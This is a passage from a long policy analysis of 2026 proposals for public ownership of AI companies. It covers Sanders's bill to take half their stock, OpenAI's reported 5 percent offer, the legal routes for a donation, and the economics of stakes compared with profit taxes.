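The bill tries to stop companies from leaving the United States. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the Treasury would treat the new owner as American if the American company's former shareholders held more than half of it. The same would apply if executives ran the new owner mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt. An AI company might therefore be able to leave by merging with a large foreign technology company, if its models and researchers moved too, though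 its data centers would be harder to move.

Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that AI work would go abroad, and one called the proposal "nutty". The risk is probably greater with future companies than with existing ones, because researchers could leave an American developer and start a rival overseas, where the Treasury would struggle to collect any shares.

Financial restructuring might be easier than moving. The tax applies to stock and partnership interests but not to loans, royalties or cash bonuses tied to the share price. A developer could raise money by selling a percentage of its future revenue, which would leave less profit for shareholders, including the fund. It could also pay its spare cash to shareholders before the tax took effect, 90 days after the bill became law. The bill has a rule for share buybacks but no similar rule for dividends. A company that underpaid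 the tax would owe 60 percent of its stock instead of 50, but that penalty would not apply to restructuring that was legal.

### Sanders's case and the replies

Sanders argues that the public already has a claim on AI companies because their models learned from the public's books, songs, journalism and conversations. In the Senate on 1 June he described the stock as "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. His comparison makes sense for developers such as OpenAI, which may owe no tax on profits for years. Sanders also wants public representatives inside the companies, where they could object to a harmful decision before it took effect.

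Somin replied that almost everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, so the argument could justify taking nearly any property. He added that authors can sue developers who copied their work illegally, whereas a public fund would not pay those authors in particular. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a good answer to the second point, which is that much of the training data came from ordinary people's posts and videos, and tracing each person's contribution would be impractical. But people all over the world made that material, and Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States.

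David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, blamed the developers for the bill's appeal. He wrote on 5 June that Altman and Amodei had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses, and that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks still opposed the bill. He warned that a government with direct control of AI would use it for surveillance and to enforce political conformity. The same day, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in the companies.

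Sacks's fear applies more to this bill than to a passive stake, because the commission would have voting rights and board seats. The limits on commissioners' party membership and dismissal reduce the risk, but a determined president might overcome them. Somin asked Sanders's supporters whether they wanted someone like Trump to control the industry.

Critics at free-market think tanks focused on investment. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warned that the bill would slow innovation, and R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* urged Congress to reject milder versions as well. Bearer-Friend and Polcz agree that a stock tax would reduce investment and delay some AI development, but they think the harms of AI are worse and expect its profits to keep attracting investors. They were considering a stake too small to give the government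 control, so their judgment is weaker support for a tax of half the stock.

In July about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could cause large-scale job losses. They called for AI that "complements humans", a goal that does not depend on who owns the shares. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) discusses their letter alongside the bill. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, thought a fund could be a start but doubted that Washington had the discipline to run it well. The problems he raised included how the fund would earn income and what would happen if AI stocks fell.

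### What 69 percent of Americans supported

News reports in July, including Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026), presented half-ownership as a majority position. The 69% figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll of 1,690 US adults conducted on 18 and 19 June. Verasight named no outside sponsor.

The survey asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". A random half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69 percent of those 849 people supported it. The other 841 read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64 percent supported it. With samples of this size, a five-point gap could easily be chance.

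Most of the support was mild. Among people who did not see Sanders's name, 21 percent supported the proposal strongly and 48 percent "somewhat". They had no "don't know" option, and about a third of the sample chose "not sure" on another question that offered that answer. The bill was only a day old, and the question mentioned neither the loss to existing shareholders nor the government's votes. The result is good evidence that people like the basic idea, but weak evidence that they would support the bill after a campaign against it.

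JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found similar support for sharing the gains but did not tie it to taking half the stock. In Verasight's survey, regulation was more popular than public ownership, with 89 percent wanting independent reviews of the most powerful models before release and 81 percent wanting the government to be able to block a dangerous one.

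### The bill in December 2026

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill does not appear to have received a vote by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a senator would have to reintroduce it. A new version would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

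## Trump's interest and OpenAI's 5% offer, June and July 2026

In the month that Sanders introduced his bill, the Trump administration was considering a smaller, voluntary form of public ownership, in which companies would donate shares to the government instead of paying them as a tax. OpenAI had suggested the idea, and in July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had offered a 5 percent stake. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has published any terms, and most of the details come from anonymous sources.

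### How the idea became public

Sam Altman first proposed a government stake to Trump in early 2025 and discussed it periodically with senior officials afterwards, according to two unnamed people cited in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published the story on 4 June 2026, two days after Sanders announced his plan. One of its sources said the returns might fund a dividend for every American household.

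Altman was in Washington that week and asked to see Sanders, and they talked for nearly an hour. According to people who knew about the conversation, Altman told the senator that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50 percent. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported this in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, and both sides confirmed to them on record that they had disagreed. Sanders wanted a share large enough to give the public power over decisions, and his spokesperson said Altman had not committed to that.

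Trump confirmed his interest on 5 June, when he told reporters on Air Force One that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). He thought people would like AI better if they benefited from it, and he expected to discuss the idea with the leading developers at the White House the following week. The remarks surprised technology executives, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Industry supporters of the idea had been discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

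Five days later Trump predicted that "the public will become very rich" if the companies gave something back, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*. The executives had reportedly not yet received invitations. By mid-June the meeting still had not happened, according to the news site Semafor. The government had also just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which made a friendly discussion of donations less likely.

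In a podcast interview that month, Vice President JD Vance said Trump was open to partial stakes as a form of sovereign wealth fund, and argued that taxes alone would not spread trillions of dollars of new wealth widely enough, according to Digital Today. Vance also said the president preferred equity to cash payouts.

### The report of 2 July

The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarizes the story, which relied on two people familiar with the talks. Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modeled on Alaska's. He had reportedly raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The newspaper described the talks as early and conceptual. OpenAI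 declined to comment. Six days before the report, the company had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A week later a CNBC interviewer asked Altman about the 5 percent, and he said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). His answer casts doubt on the details but is not a denial that OpenAI had offered a stake.

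| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Trump was considering ways for AI companies to give the public a stake | Trump, on record |
| Trump preferred equity to cash payouts | Vance, on record |
| Altman proposed a government stake to Trump in early 2025 | Unnamed people |
| Altman wanted OpenAI and its main rivals to give 5 percent each | Unnamed people; Altman disputed unspecified parts of the reports |
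| Bessent and Lutnick preferred different ways of holding the shares | Unnamed people |
| Anthropic was not in the talks | Unnamed people; the company declined to comment |

The on-record statements show that the president liked the general idea. The percentage, the list of companies and the Alaskan model come only from the unnamed sources.

### What the plan contained and what it left open

OpenAI would have donated its shares, so taxpayers would not have paid for them. According to Semafor, Altman pictured a mix of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government created for children. Trump's cabinet was divided between those models. Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

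The administration's 2025 plan for a sovereign wealth fund had failed partly because of worries about the national debt, but the government would not have to borrow to receive donated shares. Lutnick had also discussed a "national and economic security fund" for money that Japan and South Korea had promised to invest under trade deals, though it is unclear whether AI shares would have gone into it.

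Press accounts of the talks left these questions open:

- whether OpenAI would issue new shares or an existing shareholder would give up some of its own
- whether the shares would carry votes, and who would cast them
- when the fund could sell, and whether it could sell at all
- who would run the fund and choose any other investments
- whether the public's 5 percent would shrink when the company issued more shares
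- whether payments would go to every resident, every citizen, every household or only children
- what the companies would receive in return, if anything.

Voting rights matter less at OpenAI than they would elsewhere, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints its board. The right to sell the shares matters more, because a fund that could not sell might have nothing to pay out for years. OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to figures from The Information that Lichtenberg cites. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

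The source of the shares determines who bears the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares, every existing owner would lose a twentieth of the value of its holding. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, probably owned about 22 percent of the company after the March funding round, so it would bear roughly $9.5 billion of a $42.6 billion gift. Microsoft would lose about $10 billion.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI met a lot of resistance when he argued that the public already owned about 26 percent of the company through the Foundation. The Foundation has a public mission, but it is closer to a very large charity than to Alaska's fund because Americans cannot elect its directors or claim a payment from it.

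### What 5 percent is worth

In July, OpenAI was still valued at the $852 billion that investors had agreed to in March. Five percent of that is $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. Alaska's fund holds about a thousand times as much per resident. If a national fund kept the OpenAI shares and paid out 4 percent of their value each year, each person would receive about $5.

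Stakes in the other companies would have made the fund considerably larger. Five percent of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion in July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The table below uses later valuations for OpenAI (from November 2026) and Anthropic (the lower of the two published in early December). For Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, it uses approximate market values from the end of 2025.

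| Company | Valuation | Value of 5 percent | Per US resident, once | Per resident each year at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| Anthropic | $1.57 trillion | $78.5 billion | $230 | $9 |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | $190 billion | $556 | $22 |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion | $85 billion | $249 | $10 |
| All four | $8.3 trillion | $416 billion | $1,216 | $49 |

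A family of four would receive almost $200 a year if all four companies took part. About two-thirds of the money would come from Alphabet and Meta, whose main business is advertising. If only OpenAI and Anthropic took part, each person would get about $16 a year.

These sums are far too small to make anyone "very rich", the outcome Trump had predicted. Paying every resident $1,000 a year would require a fund of about $8.6 trillion, if the fund paid out 4 percent annually. If the fund owned 5 percent of each company, the companies together would have to be worth $171 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. At anything like today's valuations, the payment would be mainly symbolic. The companies could reach $171 trillion if they far outgrew today's economy, and a stake would then be most useful to people who had lost their wages.

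The same shares look more substantial to the government as a whole. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. That would pay for a large federal program for a year or two, but it is only about $175 per person.

### Putting the shares into children's accounts

Trump Accounts would divide the gift among fewer people. The United States has roughly 73 million children under 18, so $42.6 billion would give each of them about $580. A newborn's $580 would grow to about $1,400 in today's money by age 18 if it earned 5 percent a year after inflation. When the accounts opened on 4 July, families had signed up just over 6 million children, according to Semafor's *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. Dividing the gift among only those children would have given each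 about $7,000 and left out families who had not heard of the program or had not filled in the form.

By law, Trump Accounts can hold only funds that track the broad US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Somebody would have to sell the donated OpenAI shares and put the money into index funds. A child would then benefit from OpenAI's growth only to the extent that the company was in the index. This makes the accounts safer than a fund of AI shares, but a poor hedge against a future in which a few AI companies earn most of the income.

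Two further rules blocked a gift of stock from OpenAI. Shortly before the launch, the U.S. Treasury announced that it would accept large philanthropic gifts of stock for the accounts, but only if the company was public and the government could readily sell the shares. OpenAI was still private, whereas SpaceX had listed in June, so one of its senior executives could give $320 million of its stock in July. Gifts for a whole group of children must also come from charities or governments, and OpenAI's operating company is neither. The OpenAI Foundation could give some of its own shares after an IPO, but it would then bear the entire cost instead of sharing it with OpenAI's other investors.

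### What law a donation would need

NOTUS's sources did not know how an AI company could legally give shares to the government, and they thought this might block the plan. The *Financial Times* reported that the transfer might require an act of Congress. No law like the CHIPS Act, which the government used to acquire its stake in Intel, covers AI developers.

Existing laws on gifts allow some donations, but they do not fit a permanent fund. One law lets the Treasury accept donated shares, but it must sell them and use the money to reduce the public debt. Five percent of OpenAI would have paid off about 0.1 percent of that debt. The Commerce Department has a broader power to accept and keep property, but only to support its own work, and payments to every household would be hard to justify as part of that work.

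Congress would also have to approve a new government corporation to run the fund, if it were set up like the one that runs Alaska's. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars federal agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act for the government unless a law specifically authorizes it. An existing department could hold the shares directly, as Commerce does with Intel's, but then a cabinet secretary who answers to the president would manage them.

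Paying the public a dividend is the hardest step to take without Congress. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, officials who receive money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it. The government could therefore own billions of dollars of OpenAI shares, sell some, and still have no authority to send anyone a check. Congress could pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for Social Security, so the dividend would not need a new vote each year. Without one, legislators could cut the payment, as Alaska's legislators have done.

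Trump Accounts avoid much of this difficulty because Congress has already created them and allowed outside gifts. They are probably the easiest legal route for a listed company's shares. The companies could also give shares to a private trust that paid people directly, but the government would not own them.

The donors also have legal duties. Directors can usually defend a reasonable corporate gift, and OpenAI's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, and their shareholders could sue over a donation of $190 billion from Alphabet or $85 billion from Meta, which would be far larger than normal corporate giving. Unlike a pledge under the Windfall Clause, this gift would cost them the full amount at once.

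The government could buy the shares instead of receiving them as a gift. But Congress would have to provide $42.6 billion for 5 percent of OpenAI at its July valuation, nearly five times what the government paid for its Intel stake.

### How the other companies and Congress responded

Anthropic appears to have stayed out of the talks. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. Another unnamed source told Reuters the same on 2 July, a few hours after the *Financial Times* story appeared. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, is stronger than the evidence, since Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not immediately respond. Anthropic had supported sovereign wealth funds and capital accounts in its policy papers, but that did not commit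 it to Altman's plan or to a 5 percent stake.

Semafor reported in June that executives at Meta and Microsoft had responded coldly to the idea of government stakes. Google does not seem to have taken a public position. By 2 July, none of the three companies that Altman hoped would join OpenAI had indicated that it would. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed the idea with the White House. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, even those that had praised the idea, would seriously try to carry it out.

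OpenAI's rivals had a reason not to donate equity. If a donation made the public friendlier to AI, every developer would benefit, but only the donor's shareholders would pay. Unless a law required them all to give, each company would do best if the others gave and it did not. That probably explains why Altman wanted all the companies to give the same percentage.

Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. The Next Web suggested that it was a hedge against a larger loss, because Sanders was seeking half of the stock. As a hedge, giving up 5 percent would benefit shareholders only if it reduced the chance of losing 50 percent by at least 10 percentage points. The Sanders bill had little prospect of passing a Republican Congress, so 5 percent looks like a high price for protection against that bill alone. The offer might still have been worthwhile if it also protected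 OpenAI from other taxes or made the government easier to deal with.

Some executives thought nationalization was a real danger. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He blamed companies that boasted about replacing workers with AI.

The offer had critics on the left and right in Congress. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called government stakes a "head-scratcher". Another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, raised concerns at a Senate Banking Committee hearing and said he trusted the leaders of AI companies "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". Sanders considered a small stake inadequate because it would leave the existing owners in control. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed and dismissed the offer as "tip money". The plan needed an act of Congress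 but had few visible supporters there in the summer of 2026.

### The offer in December 2026

No agreement on a government stake in OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. Altman's July remark about inaccuracies seems to be the last direct public comment on the 5 percent offer from either side, although talks could have continued privately.

Matching the 5 percent offer would now cost OpenAI's owners about $20 billion more than in July, based on the company's November valuation. OpenAI also remains private, so the Treasury still could not accept its shares for Trump Accounts under the July rules. It could accept Anthropic's shares, which have traded on Nasdaq since November.

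## Would a public stake work? The arguments of 2026

Supporters of public ownership made two main promises in 2026. The public would share the gains as an owner if AI replaced workers, and under Bernie Sanders's plan it would also have a say in how companies developed the technology. Critics on the left and right answered that taxes and regulation could achieve both with less risk. The question was still open in October, when Trump told *TIME* he "might" take a national share of AI companies, according to Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

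### Shares as insurance for lost wages

When a company replaces workers with AI, it stops paying their wages and starts paying an AI developer. The developer's profits and share price should rise, so people who owned its shares would gain just as their jobs became less secure.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this reasoning to its limit in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argued that wages have kept up with wealth because machines need people to operate them, and that full automation would remove this brake on inequality. Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the forecast combines several separate assumptions about matters such as how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

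Most households cannot buy enough of this insurance for themselves. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, modeled the problem mathematically in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which AI agents wrote from his outline; he wrote only the preface. In the paper's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. Because AI shares pay off in that situation, investors bid up their price in advance. With a 1 percent yearly chance of such an advance, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends.

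The doubling depends on illustrative numbers, but the logic matters for how a public fund acquires its shares. Founders and early investors hold many of the most valuable stakes and do not sell them to ordinary savers. If a fund received some of those shares as a gift, it would give the public insurance it could not otherwise buy, whereas a fund that bought listed shares would pay the inflated price.

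The amount of lost pay that the shares would cover depends on the size of the stake and on how much of that pay becomes developers' profit. Suppose employers save $1 trillion a year in wages and pay all of it to the developers, who have no extra costs. Corporate tax at 21 percent leaves $790 billion. A fund that owns 5 percent of the companies has a claim on about $40 billion of that, or 4 percent of the lost wages.

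| Part of the lost wages that becomes developers' profit | Covered by a 5 percent stake | Covered by a 50 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 40% |
| Half | 2% | 20% |
| A tenth | 0.4% | 4% |

AI could also create profits far larger than the wages it replaces. In Chen's example, the owners of AI gain at least three times what the household loses, so they could compensate the household in full by giving up a third of their gains. A third is still several times more than a 5 percent stake would collect.

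A payment large enough to live on would need an enormous fund. Paying $10,000 a year to 270 million adults costs $2.7 trillion. At a 4 percent payout, the fund would have to hold about $67 trillion, roughly the value of every company listed in the United States at the end of 2025. If the fund owned half of the AI companies, their combined value would have to be about $135 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are together worth around $8.3 trillion, so they would have to grow 16-fold. If the fund owned only 5 percent, they would have to grow more than 160-fold, to a value 11 times what the world produces in a year.

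### Where the gains might go instead

The developers may not keep much of the money that employers save. Garicano and Saa-Requejo pointed out in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a business can switch AI models by changing a setting. Developers therefore have to compete on price, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge. In May 2026 the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

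Garicano and Saa-Requejo compared the developers with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue from the invention on staying ahead of competitors and needed a rescue by 1980. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expected more of AI's profits to go to suppliers with few rivals, including the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the three main makers of memory chips. They thought owners of land with a good grid connection could also gain. A fund that held only developers' shares would not share in any of these gains.

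Closed models nevertheless had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to MIT and Georgia Tech research cited by Brookings. But high revenue can yield little profit. In May, Anthropic told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, or about 5 cents per dollar.

Profits from AI could rise sharply if developers stopped releasing cheap open models. The blogger Martin Alderson said he would pay ten times the current price for AI, and he warned in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that a few companies could then collect much of the difference. In that case, shares in the developers would be good insurance against losing work to AI. But if competition kept AI cheap while it still replaced workers, the shares would pay little. Lower prices would help people who had an income, but someone who had lost a salary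 would get little from either the shares or the cheaper goods.

A broad index fund would cover more of these possibilities. Free Exchange's *How to share the AI windfall* (2026), a column in *The Economist*, notes that such a fund does not have to pick winners, because companies that do well automatically make up more of it. It would include Nvidia and the businesses that save money by using AI, but would leave out most land and many foreign suppliers. Because its holdings are spread more widely, it would gain less if a few developers took most of the profits.

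### Is the government already betting on AI?

The columnist Allison Schrager opposed a public fund because the government already gains from AI through taxes on companies, workers and investors. Schrager (2026), in *AI might be a great investment --- but not for the government*, called the government "long AI because it is long GDP growth". Since the government runs a deficit, buying AI shares would double that bet with borrowed money. Schrager thought a sensible hedge would do well when AI did badly, and suggested call centers or organic farms.

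Schrager's argument assumes that tax revenue will keep up with the economy. The average rich country raises about half of its tax revenue from labor, as Free Exchange points out, and the United States is especially dependent on it. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood worked out what happens to that revenue as wages become less important. According to Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the most a government can raise from a tax on labor, as a fraction of the economy's output, is

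*L* / (1 + *εL*)

where *L* is labor's share of output and *ε* measures how much people cut their working hours when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and labor receives two-thirds of output, the limit is 50 percent of output. It falls to 29 percent if labor receives one-third, and to under 10 percent if labor receives a tenth. The economy might grow so much that the government still collected more dollars than before, but it would be taxing a shrinking part of the total.

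Schrager is therefore probably right about an AI boom that leaves most people in work, and about an AI crash, when the fund and tax revenue would fall together. But supporters of a fund worry that AI will grow quickly while wages do not, and in that case AI shares would protect both the budget and households. Donated shares also avoid the problem of borrowing.

### A profits tax as a silent stake

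Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the idea of a government stake in OpenAI with "JUST. TAX. THEM.", Axios reported. A tax and a stake are similar policies. A company that makes a $100 profit pays $21 in federal corporate tax and keeps $79 for its owners. If the government charged no tax but held 21 percent of the shares, it would also receive $21 when the company paid out the whole profit.

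The law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah, drawing on work by the economist Dean Baker, compared the tax to a partnership. He explained in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that the government shares in losses too, because a company can subtract past losses from later taxable profits.

The government is also a partner in new investment. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. A profitable company that spends $100 on chips pays $21 less tax, so the government has in effect bought 21 percent of the chips. If the chips bring in $110, the government collects $23.10 in tax. That is a 10 percent return on its $21, the same return the company makes on its $79.

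Korinek and Lockwood divide profit into the normal return, which is what investors need to make a project worthwhile, and rents, which are anything above it. A tax like the one in the chip example does not tax the normal return, so it does not discourage investment, but it still collects 21 percent of any rents. The two are hard to tell apart, because one company's huge profit may only make up for the risk that it would fail as its competitors did.

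Taxes on shareholders enlarge the government's silent stake. Unleash Prosperity (2026), a group that opposed the Sanders bill, adds a typical 5 percent state tax and the top rate of 23.8 percent on dividends and capital gains to the federal corporate tax. Together, these would take about $44 of every $100 that a company earned and paid out. The share is usually lower, because pension funds and many foreign investors pay little or no US tax on their gains, and shareholders owe no tax on a rise in value until they sell.

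The main practical differences between a profits tax and a gift of non-voting shares are these:

| | Profits tax | Non-voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| When the public gets cash | When the company has a taxable profit | When it pays a dividend or buys back shares, or when the fund sells |
| Which companies contribute | Any that make a taxable profit | Only those whose shares the fund holds |
| How a company could avoid paying | Extra deductions, or moving profits to low-tax countries | Paying out money in other forms, such as royalties or bonuses |
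| How a later government could undo it | Congress cuts the rate | The government sells the shares or gives them back |

For a company that loses money while investors expect large profits later, the best reason to prefer shares to the profits tax is that shares can gain value before there are profits to tax. If the company's valuation rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion over five loss-making years, the tax collects nothing in that time, while a 21 percent stake gains $189 billion. But the fund has to sell shares to spend the gain.

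Shares are also harder to avoid than taxes. Baker, in *Trump Has the Grain of a Good Idea with His Intel Extortion*, wrote that the government collected less than 17 percent of corporate profits in tax, and only 12 percent in 2019. Baker would have every corporation give the government a non-voting stake equal to the tax rate instead of paying the tax. At 21 percent, a $10 billion dividend would bring the government $2.1 billion, and a $400 billion takeover would bring it $84 billion. Managers could not easily shortchange the government without doing the same to their other shareholders.

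Free Exchange adds that shares avoid the argument over which country may tax a multinational company. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes taxing the most profitable companies at a higher rate worldwide, but this alternative depends on many governments agreeing.

Neither a tax nor a stake is permanent. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 percent to 21, giving up two-fifths of the government's claim on future profits in one vote. Taking back a public fund's shares would be more conspicuous, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that if a stake rests only on a contract, this administration or the next could unwind it without consulting the public. Unless a law made the shares hard to give up, they would not protect the public against companies that later became rich enough to lobby for lower taxes.

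Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes if wages shrank while people still consumed most of what the economy produced. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise as much as all US taxes do now. They would tax AI services sold to households but exempt those sold to businesses, to avoid discouraging production. If AI systems eventually used most resources for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital itself, at about 4 percent of its value a year in the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model.

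Korinek and Lockwood support public shareholdings as a way to prepare, because nobody knows how far AI will go, and they argue that a stake can raise money without discouraging investment. This is convincing when a government buys the shares with tax revenue, which is the case they describe. A compulsory transfer such as Sanders's is closer to a one-time tax on existing capital, which they consider impractical because investors would see it as expropriation. If investors feared a second levy, they would put less money into AI. A note on the paper discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

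### When the regulator owns shares

A government with shares in a developer loses money when it delays one of the developer's models. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expected this to make the government relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it was unsuitable.

The size of this conflict depends on the size of the stake. If a delay would cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent from the $1.57 trillion reported in early December, the government has an interest in avoiding it even without a stake, because lower profits mean less tax revenue. If shareholders' 79 percent of future profits is worth $1.57 trillion, the 21 percent the government takes in tax is worth about $417 billion.

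| What the government has | Its loss if Anthropic's value falls by 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Future corporate tax at the full 21 percent rate | $21 billion |
| A 5 percent stake | $3.9 billion |
| A 50 percent stake | $39 billion |
| The value of a 5 percent stake, invested in all listed US companies instead | $0.09 billion |

By this measure, a 5 percent stake adds less than a fifth to the government's existing conflict of interest, while half-ownership would nearly triple it. The loss of $3.9 billion is about what the federal government spends in five hours.

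Politicians may care more about the loss on the shares than these figures suggest. The share price would fall the same day and there would be an obvious official to blame, while the lost tax would be spread over decades and go unnoticed. If customers moved to OpenAI during the delay, the government would also recover some of the tax from OpenAI, but a fund that held only Anthropic's shares would recover nothing. Regular payments to households would add to the pressure. UAO's *The State Buys In* (2026), written for large investors, predicts that a dividend would create a "political constituency for AI profitability itself".

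Sanders and Schneier's main example is Norway, where they argue that dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. This is weak evidence against public shareholding in particular, because Norway's fund invests only abroad and the state would depend on oil taxes even if it owned no shares.

Better evidence comes from American environmental law. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Governments ran those facilities outright, so a small passive stake would probably have a weaker effect.

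Ownership could also make politicians more cautious. Avi-Yonah pointed out that voters might blame the government if a company it partly owned caused serious harm. That would give officials a reason to prevent accidents, or possibly to hide them.

Non-voting shares would keep the government from running the company through votes, but UAO says that a large shareholder without votes "still has the regulator's phone". The conflict described here would remain, because it arises when the government decides as a regulator.

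Independent trustees could keep management of the shares separate from regulation of AI, but that separation has become harder to guarantee. In an article for the think tank CEPR, Baker warned that after a recent Supreme Court ruling the president could choose who ran any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Congress could put the shares in a trust outside the government, but it would then have less control over how the trustees used the money.

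Selling the donated shares and buying an index fund would reduce the conflict most. In the example, this would cut the government's loss from $3.9 billion to about $90 million, but it would also remove most of the insurance. Holding equal percentages of every leading developer is a compromise. The government would have no reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic, though it might still favor both over a start-up, as Schrager feared.

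### Could a stake become a bailout?

Some critics see a government stake as "a bailout dressed up in the language of populism," Quartz reported. A gift of shares would not literally be a bailout, because the company would receive no public money. Buying new shares would give the company cash, while buying shares from existing investors would let them exit at today's prices.

Baker's objection concerns purchases of this kind. Baker believes AI shares are in a bubble, noting that Nvidia was at one point worth almost 20 percent of yearly US output, while Microsoft peaked at about 6 percent in the 1990s. Baker's *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* predicted that a fund would end up sending more money to billionaires. Sanders's fund would take its shares without paying for them, so the warning applies more to a later fund that buys shares than to his bill.

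A stake might still help a company indirectly. UAO puts OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at roughly $14 billion and suggests that a government shareholding before the IPO would reassure investors that politicians would not attack the company or tax it heavily. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) similarly suspected that a fund would protect developers from regulation and competition. Experts disagreed about how much help OpenAI needed. On a CFR podcast in July, Rebecca Patterson said the company had plenty of access to capital, while Sebastian Mallaby doubted that its finances were so healthy.

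Lenders might also take the stake as a sign that the government would rescue OpenAI, and charge it less interest. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac benefited from such a belief for decades, although private investors owned them and the government said it did not guarantee their debts. The Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore estimated in 2005 that this belief lowered their borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points. When they were failing in 2008, their regulator took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion by buying preferred shares.

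If OpenAI had $200 billion of debt, an interest rate 0.4 percentage points lower would save it $800 million a year. Five percent of the company is worth $62.5 billion, so cheaper borrowing alone would be a poor reason to give the shares away. The gain would be much larger in a crisis, when only companies that lenders expect the government to rescue can still borrow.

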